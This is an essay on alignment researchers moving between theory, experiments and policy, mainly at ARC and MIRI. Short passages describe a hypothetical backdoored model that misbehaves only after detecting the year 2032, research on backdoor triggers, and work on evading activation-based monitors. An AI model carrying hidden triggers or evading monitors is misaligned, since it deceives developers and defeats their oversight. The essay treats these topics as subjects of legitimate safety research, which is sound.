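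Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from the finished code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, studying them after training might be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Winer admits that ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

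This work requires spotting loopholes in definitions, knowing some cryptography, and carrying out long calculations with probability distributions. Little of it requires experience training models. For example, ARC has solved the problem of estimating how often a random point satisfies all of the random linear conditions in a list. The algorithm takes the conditions one at a time. After each one, it replaces the function it has built so far with the closest low-degree polynomial, because the average of such a polynomial is easy to calculate exactly. Approximation by low-degree polynomials is a standard technique in learning theory, so Christiano's doctorate was good preparation.

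Looking for loopholes is the part of theoretical work most likely to benefit from experimental experience. People who design tests for language models soon learn to ask how a model could pass without having the ability being tested, and an explanation that merely states the answer uses a similar loophole. But cryptographers also learn this habit without working on language models.

### Jacob Hilton

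Hilton came to AI from a more distant branch of mathematics. His doctorate was in mathematical logic, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Haim Hilton* gives the title of his 2016 dissertation at the University of Leeds as *Combinatorics of countable ordinal topologies*. Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite. He published a paper the same year on a version of the pigeonhole principle for them. (The ordinary principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.)

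The next paper on Jacob Hilton's dblp page is from December 2019 and is about a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Over the next three years he helped write TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and an influential paper on training models to follow instructions, which Christiano also co-wrote. He also studied what happens when training optimizes a model too strongly for an imperfect measure of what people want. By July 2022, Hilton knew the field well enough to publish a deep learning curriculum for people who wanted to work on alignment.

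Mathematicians could make this kind of change quickly at the time. OpenAI (2019) reported that all six fellows in one class had gone from machine-learning beginners to full-time staff after a six-month apprenticeship, and it listed mathematics among the fields whose expertise had proved useful. OpenAI had chosen the fellows carefully, so most mathematicians might have taken longer.

Hilton's first theoretical papers with ARC colleagues appeared in September and October 2024. One gives a formal treatment of backdoors, hidden features that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Specialists in theoretical computer science accepted it for the ITCS conference, but it is hard to tell what Hilton contributed because the paper lists its four authors alphabetically and one of them is Christiano.

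These papers came about 20 months after his last one with OpenAI colleagues, which appeared in January 2023. He may have spent some of that time learning a new subject, but theoretical results often take a long time anyway. For example, Christiano and two co-authors described the estimation method in Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper in an appendix in 2022, but ARC did not publish the theorem about its speed until 2026.

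Hilton returned to theory, but in a different subject from the one he had studied. ARC's estimates concern probabilities in large finite systems and have little to do with infinite ordinals. He could bring general mathematical technique from Leeds, such as the ability to follow a long proof and notice when a step fails, but he must have learned much of the specific mathematics later. His career suggests that mathematical technique can survive several years of experimental work and a change of subject, but it provides no evidence that experimental work can teach that technique to someone who lacks it.

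Hilton has also continued to do experiments. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on how attackers can evade defences that monitor a model's internal activity, and in 2025 he co-wrote another on how one model can pass traits to a second through data that seems unrelated to those traits. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, he became ARC's executive director. He stayed on as vice-president of research when Christiano took over.

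### ARC's experiments on its own methods

If experimental experience helps at ARC, the benefit should be easiest to see in how its researchers test their theories. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer testing this model in 2026 might never see it fail, although the failure would become common later.

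Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with one, two or four layers. Each output was a particular next token (a word or part of a word) following a random input of a certain kind, such as a jumble of Spanish. They first ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce any of these tokens.

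The method closest to ARC's theory collected the model's internal state just before each output and split it into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real states could yield about 4 billion artificial ones, which might include events that never occurred in the sample. A rival method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. It ran the model on those inputs more often than they would naturally occur and gave them less weight in the average to compensate.

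Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling generally did better than the method based on ARC's theory. One possible reason is that ARC's method assumes independence. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a random number between −1 and 1 and its square do, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the estimate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in ARC's method because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, and developers who can find such inputs can already train the model against them.

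Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of input and finalised them before trying four more, so that they couldn't unconsciously tailor the methods to the test. The results were similar on both sets. Hilton had certainly practised careful experimental design at OpenAI, but any well-trained doctoral student in machine learning would probably have taken the same precaution.

The 2026 paper, on which Christiano and Hilton were joint senior authors, had better results on an easier problem, networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The theorem guarantees an advantage over sampling on sufficiently wide networks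 but doesn't specify how wide, so the team had to run experiments to find out what happens at a realistic width.

They also tested the theory behind the design. Based on their error analysis, they had made two corrections to the basic algorithm, one of which was to calculate certain variances exactly. As the analysis had predicted, the error stopped shrinking with network width when they removed both corrections. In another test, they gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs would need, and it could estimate probabilities 100 times too small for that many runs to detect, with a typical error below 30%.

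The algorithm was less successful at training one small network to imitate another, which it did slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The team suspects that the algorithm became less accurate as training made the weights less random. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone.

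Experiments may also have helped the theorists decide what to prove. In 2025 ARC had experimental evidence that its method could compete with sampling on random networks but only a sketch of the proof, and the full proof followed in 2026. Before ARC adopted sampling as its standard, it had no particular benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough. Researchers in both machine learning and theoretical computer science often compare a new method with a simple one, so the choice of standard may or may not reflect Christiano's and Hilton's time at OpenAI.

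These experiments seem to have needed judgement more than engineering skill, since the networks were small and the main difficulty was choosing informative comparisons. Experience running experiments probably improves that judgement. A fair test would compare ARC's papers with those of a similar group whose senior members had never worked at an AI company.

### Engineers without theoretical training

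Christiano and Hilton fit the hypothesis that people who leave experiments for theory mostly draw on theory they studied earlier. But they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because they had worked together at OpenAI and Hilton joined the organisation Christiano founded. A stronger test would be the case of a machine-learning engineer who had never studied theory, joined a theory group and produced results that theorists valued.

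Buck Shlegeris came fairly close to moving from experiments to theory, since he was a programmer who joined MIRI while it was hiring engineers for a theory-led programme. But most of his technical work there was confidential, so outside specialists can't judge it. Thomas Kwa tried theory at MIRI and stopped, but he had too little machine learning experience for his difficulties to show whether experimental skill transfers. Those difficulties are public only because he published a frank discussion of them.

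Public records are a poor guide to how many other people have tried to move into theory. An engineer who spends six months of evenings on agent foundations and gets nowhere has no reason to announce it, and one who succeeds may appear in a list of authors with no sign that she used to train models. Employers also prevent many informative cases from arising. The Alignment Research Center addressed one hiring notice to researchers "with a theoretical background", which would have discouraged engineers without one, including any who might have done well. It also lists only five full-time researchers, so it could hardly have produced many examples even if it had ignored applicants' backgrounds. A shortage of well-known cases could therefore arise either because engineers are bad at theory or because almost nobody gives them a chance.

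ARC is now looking for an engineer to help automate its research. The job includes building better tools for its researchers' AI systems and securing access to computing power. Someone could do this job very well without proving a theorem. An engineer who learned the mathematics on the job might eventually move into theory, though that would be retraining rather than a transfer of existing skills.

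A public contest may provide better evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks, and it can compare entries by accuracy and compute without knowing who wrote them. One person who had worked on the contest told Christiano that they had calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks exactly from the weights. They kept the code private and did not describe their background, so this is not yet a documented case of an engineer succeeding at theory. If ARC asked entrants about their backgrounds, it could learn whether people with engineering experience and no theoretical training can do this part of its work. It would still have to check whether a winning entry contained a new theoretical idea or was just an efficient program.

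## MIRI's hiring of engineers for a theory-led programme, 2017 to 2020

A few years before ARC opened its contest, MIRI hired software engineers to work on a research programme that theorists had designed. This is the largest documented attempt to bring engineers into a theory-led alignment group, and by MIRI's account the programme largely failed. It is hard to tell whether the engineers' skills had anything to do with the failure, mostly because MIRI kept the work secret.

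### What MIRI wanted engineers to do

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a rather unusual kind of mathematician. New hires had to share its research taste very closely. The new directions, based on ideas from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, seemed less demanding. Researchers would build software to test their intuitions, which would give them a better idea of what to try next. Soares therefore thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, and MIRI relaxed its requirements on taste somewhat.

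The aims were still theoretical. Most modern AI depends on gradient descent, which improves a network by making many small adjustments to its weights. The resulting networks often work well, but nobody understands in detail how. MIRI wanted an alternative that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent and that developers could understand from the start. It also wanted to make parts of cognition transparent, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment. Soares's goal was "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He wasn't trying to beat machine learning at its own tasks, and he warned that the new methods would not be able to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He added that people who weren't excited by MIRI's earlier theory probably wouldn't be excited by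 this either.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about that code in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing a piece of code accepts or returns. In languages with especially expressive types, a programmer can declare that a function joining lists of length m and n returns a list of length m + n. The computer will then reject the function if it might lose an item, so getting the code accepted amounts to proving a small theorem. An engineer who is good at this already has some of a mathematician's skills. MIRI was therefore asking its engineers to make a smaller change than, say, moving from training chatbots to proving theorems about agents.

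### Recruitment and training

MIRI first recruited engineers for work closer to ordinary machine learning. Its 2017 advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, offered paid trial internships of two to three months. Interns would replicate recent machine-learning papers and, if that went well, build and test prototypes of alignment ideas. They didn't need machine-learning experience. MIRI planned to try out many more people than it would keep, and its *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the summer's training led to one hire.

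In December 2017, MIRI (2017) said it aimed to hire about ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It had already hired two engineers, both with some preparation for theory. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years at Google but also had a doctorate in mathematics. Nick Tarleton had been the lead architect at a search company and had studied proposed goal systems for AI at MIRI's first summer fellowship.

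At that point MIRI especially wanted engineers with machine-learning experience. A year later, Soares wanted programmers as good as Google's best. He said they needed no doctorate, machine-learning background or research experience, but they did need to think naturally in mathematics or code and to care about the problem.

MIRI recruited mainly through workshops of four and a half days, at which computer scientists discussed risks from AI and got to know MIRI's staff. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says that eight workshops that year had produced one full-time hire and four interns, and that around ten other participants had good prospects of joining within a year. According to MIRI (2018), Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked for two years as a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, came to MIRI through one of these workshops. MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018,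 for about two and a half months each, and wanted to hire three of them.

MIRI also offered a few people with strong technical skills retraining grants for three to six months of study. It took no formal applications, and Shlegeris selected the candidates. MIRI made two of these grants in 2018, totalling $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI development. The grant may well have helped Wainwright move into AI work, but it didn't lead to a theory role at MIRI.

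Programming ability was not enough to get a job at MIRI. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes being turned down after a paid test project and a workshop. Shlegeris, who was handling his application, told him that he was a good programmer and had done well on the two-day project, but didn't have enough background in AI safety. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), another applicant says he passed an online programming quiz and was then rejected without an interview. Shlegeris gave him a list of ways to get back into consideration. He chose to work through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and this impressed Shlegeris.

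By November 2019, Shlegeris had concluded that MIRI needed to be pickier about engineers than he had originally thought. Small differences in competence seemed to produce large differences in output. The team's abstractions made good programmers faster but hindered people who struggled to learn them. Engineers also had little management, so they had to decide for themselves what to work on, which required understanding the whole programme. This undercuts Soares's hope that the new work would depend less on research taste. Shlegeris thought that with more managers, MIRI might be able to use engineers who were excellent in other ways.

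### Growth, then failure

Hiring was slow at first. MIRI (2018) reported that it had added two research staff by late November 2018, though it still considered ten achievable. A year later, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight and that a ninth would start in February 2020. This would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. That was close to the original goal, and MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

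These figures overstate the number of engineers, since the eight included Hubinger, who joined to continue his own theoretical research. Shlegeris had predicted in November 2018 that MIRI would hire about ten engineers in the following year, but it hired about five. Of the recruits MIRI described, Jeremy Schlatter probably came closest to moving from experiments to theory. He was a software engineer who had worked at OpenAI, including on its system for playing the video game *Dota 2*.

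Throughout this period, research was slower than MIRI wanted. In 2018 it partly blamed the usual difficulties of developing software. In 2019 Soares reported steady progress but said he had expected exciting results sooner. He gave the example of staring at several apparently unrelated problems for hours and then realising that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and precedence, was the right tool for all of them. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks.

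In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that the directions it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress in 2020. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. By then, MIRI's annual spending had risen from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million, although this covered all its work and included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

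### Possible explanations

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI implemented it badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong.

The project probably failed in large part because the problem was so hard. Replacing gradient descent would be an extraordinary achievement for any group, let alone one of about 20 people, and MIRI had warned its donors in 2017 that most experiments don't work. Soares also gave up partly because he thought MIRI was moving too slowly compared with the rest of AI, so the ideas could have been sound but too late to be useful. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, but that is weak evidence that it was right, since Soares had helped to invent it and the others had spent years on it.

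There is less evidence that the engineers lacked the right skills. The software delays of 2018 are consistent with a lack of skill, but software projects often run late. Shlegeris's remarks show that many capable programmers would have been a poor fit, but he was explaining why MIRI hadn't hired them, and the people it did hire had passed a demanding selection process. When MIRI changed course in 2020, it said that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from work they were particularly suited for. This is only weak evidence that MIRI didn't see the engineers as the problem, because employers tend to be generous about departing staff.

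Soares's complaints in 2019 suggest another possibility, that the programme was short of something engineers couldn't supply. If the slowest step was working out the right concepts, more programmers would not have helped much, however good they were. MIRI said at the time that it was still optimistic that more staff hours would speed up progress, and the outcome suggests it was too optimistic.

Secrecy may also have done harm. MIRI had published less and less since early 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default. Soares worried that a successful theory might help other people build more powerful AI, just as probability theory had helped researchers develop machine learning. He also said researchers had been shying away from ideas they might have to keep secret, and thought more freely in closed meetings. But he expected substantial drawbacks.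 MIRI would get less feedback from outsiders and find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.

Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, did much of his work in public. He explained in a comment on Arthur's post that some of his projects needed far more outside feedback than he could get in private. Kwa also thought that his later team at MIRI, whose problems Shlegeris pointed out from outside, had been too secretive. If the engineers' programme had similar problems, outside critics might have noticed them before 2020. But critics couldn't have made a bad theory work, so secrecy better explains how long MIRI took to change course than why the programme failed.

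The pandemic is the least convincing explanation, because MIRI had already reported slow progress in 2018 and 2019. Many of its researchers moved to shared houses in the countryside in 2020, and MIRI said they found surprisingly large benefits. Research felt faster, feedback came sooner, and people changed direction more readily. MIRI described moving away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. The pandemic did disrupt recruitment, and the applicant who had done the Lean exercises heard two months later that MIRI had stopped hiring because of it. But a MIRI board member told him that some programmes had separately slowed their hiring because they were rethinking their research.

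### Why the engineers' skills remain unknown

An engineer who quickly built a correct test of a bad idea would have saved the theorists months, and the only visible result might have been that they dropped the idea. Specialists would need to see what each engineer built or proved to judge their work, and MIRI released very little of it. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said it was useful for somebody to try such a nondisclosure policy because it would generate data about the consequences, but the policy reduced the evidence about how well the engineers' skills transferred.

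MIRI could have compared its mathematicians with its engineers, since it employed both at the same time and Soares said the new work could absorb good people of both kinds. If MIRI had recorded how long people in each group took to make their first independent contribution, and how its senior researchers rated those contributions, it would have had some of the best evidence available on whether engineering skill is useful in theoretical work. It would still have had to separate the effect of the engineers' programming experience from that of the mathematics that people like Liptrap had studied beforehand.

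Kmett's case offers a little direct evidence that programming expertise can help a theory-led group. MIRI said in 2019 that he had been very helpful to its more engineering-oriented projects, contributing ideas and some practical grounding. Kmett said he suggested new ways to frame a problem and provided software libraries that his colleagues could build on. However, MIRI's praise appeared in a fundraising appeal, and MIRI had chosen to work in the language Kmett knew best. He was also an unusual hire, and MIRI largely left him free to pursue his own goal of making programming languages both efficient and highly reliable.

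### Where the engineers went

In 2020, MIRI announced that some of the staff who had worked on the 2017 directions were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research, and the rest were moving on to other experiments. It didn't say which of them were engineers.

Two of the best-known recruits left for organisations that experiment on language models, Shlegeris for Redwood and Hubinger for Anthropic. Their moves are weak evidence of what the other recruits did, because people with public profiles are easier to follow and probably had more outside offers.

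*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) says that MIRI continued to support some theoretical work on the 2017 directions in 2021 and 2022, on a smaller scale. By then, MIRI was no longer trying to recruit engineers in large numbers. It often suggested that engineers who approached it without an obvious fit for its narrow research niches apply to Redwood.

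## Where MIRI's theorists went after 2024, including policy

MIRI's older mathematical research outlasted the engineers' programme by more than three years. The Agent Foundations team, which did that research, left at the end of June 2024 because MIRI's leaders had decided to stop supporting it. The team's later careers are unusually useful as evidence because its members did not choose when to leave. Turner and Hubinger left theory when it suited them, so a selection effect may explain part of their success. Labour economists study factory closures to avoid the same problem, since a closure also forces out workers who would never have quit.

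The closure determined when the theorists left MIRI, but they could still choose where to go. Some colleagues with other interests, including Hubinger, had already left. Those still working on agent foundations at MIRI in 2024 had passed up several years of chances to do something else, so they were probably more attached to theory than most alignment researchers.

MIRI explained the decision in its newsletter. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or turning it into an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that parting ways made the most sense. MIRI did not say what the different focus would have been, so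 it is unclear whether anyone discussed experimental work with the theorists.

The stated reason was time, not the quality of the research. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. MIRI's position has some tension in it, because MIRI wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, and a long halt would give slow theoretical work time to produce results. MIRI still funds a little technical alignment research.

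### What the theorists did next

The newsletter named only Scott Garrabrant, so the rest of the list is partly inferred. Abram Demski has written about losing his job on the team. Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also did theoretical work at MIRI and were probably on the team.

Demski described his departure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. He had spent much of the first half of the year in the discussions that led to the closure, and then applying for grants and looking for jobs. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue his research rather than switch to something else, and he mostly did.

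Demski mainly studies trust between intelligent systems. An AI that can rewrite itself has to judge whether the new version will keep the properties it cares about. It can't predict in detail what something at least as intelligent as itself will do, so it must rely on general grounds, such as understanding the new version's goals. He looks for conditions that would justify this trust, and hopes they will also help people decide when to trust an AI.

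Demski published two papers on this in 2025, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026). The first treated self-modification as a special action whose effects the agent knew for certain. The second gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is more realistic. He considers the second paper an incremental improvement.

Abram Demski has also moved slightly towards experiments. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a second, more speculative line of work in which he guesses what advice AI engineers could draw from a successful theory of trust, then uses the guess to suggest machine-learning research that people could do now. By January 2026 he had found somebody interested in trying experiments based on these ideas. If the experiments succeed, they will show that a theorist's ideas can be useful to an experimenter, but not that the theorist could have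 run the experiments himself.

Garrabrant's documented work after the closure is pure theory. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, tackled a weakness of causal graphs, the standard diagrams of which variables influence which. Suppose X is a list of measurements, Y is their average, and Z is Y plus some random noise. Someone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about Z from Y, because X already determines Y. In symbols,

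X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X, but Z is not independent of X and Y together.

No causal graph can represent all of this correctly. Garrabrant and his co-authors instead describe every possible outcome by its values on a set of separate background factors, like coordinates, and work out which factors each variable depends on. Two variables are structurally independent if they share no factors. The main theorem is that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another.

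The theory might be useful in interpretability, where researchers want to relate the activity of many neurons to a few broader concepts, much as an average relates to the measurements behind it. Garrabrant and colleagues said they were interested in this application but did not develop it. Their paper came out less than six months after the closure and listed MIRI as Garrabrant's affiliation, so he may have done most of the work before he left. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what he chose to do afterwards, and his later work is harder to trace.

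Eisenstat, who also co-wrote that paper, has developed a mathematical theory of how concepts form. Demski reviewed it in *Condensation* in November 2025, and said two months later that the theory gave him most of his hope for formally defining ideas such as agency and alignment. This is a favourable verdict from a specialist, but Demski is also Eisenstat's former colleague.

Benson-Tilsen made the largest change. He has a degree in mathematics and took leave from a doctoral programme in logic. Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* says he joined MIRI in June 2017 to work on the foundations of rational agency. After seven years there, he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). His plan is to stop the development of human-level AI and use genetic engineering to produce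 more intelligent people, who would have a better chance of solving alignment. On his Manifund page, he describes alignment as his former work.

Of these four people, three continued with theory, none switched to experiments or interpretability, and one left alignment research for another way of reducing the same danger. With so few people, a single different decision would change the pattern, but it suggests that theorists who have to find new work don't automatically move into experiments, even when experimental alignment research is growing quickly. Since none of the four tried to become an experimenter, their careers provide no direct evidence of how well they would have done.

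### Paying for theory

Demski had no funding when he announced his departure, and asked readers for monthly donations. One of them pointed out that earning an annual salary this way would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level he offered. He later obtained grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, and by January 2026 he was seeking money for 2027.

Former MIRI theorists also had trouble finding a new institution. Demski is now a research scientist at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which also runs training. In 2026, it held its first alignment seminar, an intensive retreat where participants taught one another. AFFINE is small. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*, an entry in a grants database, records $79,000 for AFFINE from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, which might support one researcher for a year. That year, the fund offered MIRI up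 to $1.6 million in matching money for a programme that was by then mostly policy and communications.

People who stayed in theory under these conditions may have been especially committed to it, since most people would look for better-paid work. They may also have had few alternatives, so their decision to stay is hard to interpret. Demski was looking for jobs as well as grants, but he did not say what kind of jobs or whether anyone made him an offer. Once he had funding, he had a reason to stay in theory, because his donors were paying him to continue his existing research. To become an experimenter, he might have had to give up that income and find someone else to pay for his retraining.

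The financial problems also make it hard to judge the theorists by their output. A researcher who spends months on grant applications will probably publish less, regardless of ability. On the other hand, Demski thinks MIRI's secrecy slowed its research by depriving it of feedback, and he has worked more openly since he left. A change in his output could therefore be due to the financial problems, the openness or the loss of his colleagues.

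### From research to persuasion

MIRI began turning to policy before it closed the team. In 2023, it said it was shifting towards broad public communication and that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its leaders now argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, so countries must agree to halt the race to build it. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It had roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate governance team.

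Soares and Yudkowsky are the clearest examples of MIRI theorists who took up this work. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller, and they have given many interviews. Soares also speaks to policymakers. MIRI says that several members of Congress told its staff the book had a valuable influence on their thinking, but it concedes that nobody yet knows how much action will follow.

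The book's success is poor evidence that theoretical research teaches people to persuade, because Yudkowsky had been writing blog posts for a wide audience since at least 2008. The book draws on his many years of practice at explaining these arguments. Reviewers also disagreed about how well he and Soares had explained them. A critic of the fundraiser quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, where she called the book more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". The MIRI employee who had praised the Agent Foundations team replied that Collier had got basic facts about the book wrong.

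### The Technical Governance Team

The theorists who lost their jobs in June 2024 did not become MIRI's policy researchers. Lisa Thiergart had founded the Technical Governance Team four months earlier, and MIRI lists nobody from Agent Foundations as a member of that team. Technical governance is policy research that depends on technical knowledge of AI, such as research on how one country could check that another was keeping to a limit on training.

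Of the listed members, only Peter Barnett, a former member of Hebbar's team, had done theoretical research at MIRI. Thiergart, who has since stepped down as leader, studied computer science and machine learning for robotics, and ran experiments on steering language models under Turner at MATS. Aaron Scher has a degree in psychology and managed research teams working on interpretability and on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users. David Abecassis was the lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics* before he studied competition between the United States and China at MATS.

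MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out the team's programme and compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team prefers what it calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, followed at some point by a coordinated halt. In November 2025 the team published an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research.

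It then published a series of posts defending the agreement against objections, such as that countries that had signed might run secret projects or that countries that had not might build superintelligence themselves. Theorists could contribute a good deal to this work. People who prove theorems are used to looking for cases that meet every stated condition and still break the conclusion, and people drafting an agreement have to look for the same kind of gap. Drafters also need a clear account of which AI systems would be dangerous and why, a problem MIRI's researchers had been working on for two decades.

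But much of the team's work needs knowledge of actual AI systems. In December 2025, Scher estimated how quickly developers are learning to match existing models with less computation. He tracked the smallest amount of training computation anyone had needed to reach each of several levels of ability, and concluded that it might be falling by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take only about 1.7 × 10²³ a year later, so a fixed limit on training would soon let dangerous models through. This is a good reason for an agreement to restrict research as well as computation.

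Scher's estimate required judgement about messy data. At one level of ability, the measured rate was about 30,000-fold a year, but it fell to about 3,300-fold if he left out one model released a week before its rival. Work in agent foundations doesn't prepare someone to notice this. Scher had already worked with people who ran experiments on models, so if his earlier alignment work helped him, it is an example of empirical skill transferring to governance.

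The team's 2026 work focused even more on hardware. MIRI lists studies of whether a country could hide a training run by spreading it across many sites, how information might leak from a data centre, and whether limits on the connections between chips could prove that nobody was using them for training. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that, by the end of June, the team had six papers due to appear at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The team's answers depend on facts about chips and networks that Demski's theorems leave out, although his question of when one agent can trust another sounds similar to the problem of verifying a treaty.

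### What policy work required them to learn

A researcher moving into policy has to learn how governments work, even with the right technical knowledge. In December 2025, MIRI said its governance team had mostly studied broad questions, such as whether monitoring AI chips was possible at all, and was only beginning to work out specifics, such as exactly which laws would require tamper-proof monitoring and what a legislature could do first. It was looking for people with policy experience and for writers who could make dense technical material engaging, skills that a group of researchers might reasonably lack.

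They have learned some of this on the job. MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington, and that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. Scher spoke to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General about verification, and the governance team took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. By late 2026, Scher was writing public statements that MIRI's leaders endorsed on the institute's behalf.

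The team has also trained newcomers. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) advertised an eight-week fellowship paying $1,200 a week for full-time project work. MIRI ran a fellowship in summer 2026 and then published *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research*, which says that the promising researchers MIRI has seen had spent significant time getting to know the field before they started a fellowship or internship. This suggests that even people with good technical backgrounds need some retraining.

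None of this shows whether theoretical skill helps with experiments. Someone can write an excellent treaty clause without ever diagnosing a failed training run. Policy results are also a poor measure of skill, because a government can ignore a sound proposal. In April 2026, after years of this work by MIRI and others, Senator Bernie Sanders said Congress had not seriously discussed the threat. Some government jobs involve testing models, as Christiano's did, but in those cases the tests themselves would be the useful evidence.

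### A move from communications to theory

Gretta Duleba moved in the opposite direction, from communications towards technical research. She managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky write and launch the book. Afterwards she had too little to do, and thought she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communications. In January 2026 she began working full time towards technical alignment research, and left MIRI on good terms at about the same time.

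Duleba's background is mainly in computer science and software engineering, so she is close to the missing case of an engineer who tries to become a theorist. She is learning John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, which, like Eisenstat's, concerns how concepts form. Duleba says in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that she lacked several important pieces of background and has spent more of the year studying than having new ideas. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth give her about a week's work. She plans to write up the parts of his thinking that he has never properly explained, which should draw on both her communications experience and her technical training.

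It is too early to judge her research, and retraining with an expert would account for much of any success. MIRI paid her no salary while she studied, and she was waiting to hear about a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

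## Why the number of moves is not a measure of how well skills transfer

Shlegeris, Hubinger, Turner and Kwa all moved from theory to experiments, while few people have publicly set out to move from more practical work to theory, as Duleba did. The number of moves in each direction depends on how many people tried, whether their failures became public and what they already knew, as well as on how well skills transfer. The count could therefore be very lopsided even if an experimenter's skills were as useful in theory as a theorist's are in experiments.

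### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 theorists and 100 experimenters, and 40% of each group could succeed at the other kind of work. Fifty theorists try experiments, but only five experimenters try theory. If the people who try are typical of their groups, 20 theorists and two experimenters succeed. There are then ten times as many successful moves towards experiments as towards theory, although the success rate is the same in both directions.

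The count is a product of three numbers:

successful moves = (size of group) × (share who try) × (success rate of those who try)

In the example, the groups differ only in the share who try to move. The count can even be higher for the group that is less likely to succeed. If 80% of the experimenters could succeed at theory, four of the five who try would do so. There would still be five times as many successful moves towards experiments, although experimenters would be twice as likely as theorists to succeed when they tried.

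Real groups also differ in size. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026. An AI classifier labelled 657 of them as interpretability and 27 as agent foundations. This exaggerates the gap, because theorists often publish elsewhere, but experimenters probably outnumber theorists by a wide margin. If both groups were equally willing and able to move, most moves would be towards theory. Experimenters must be less willing or less able to move than theorists, and we can't tell which from the number of moves.

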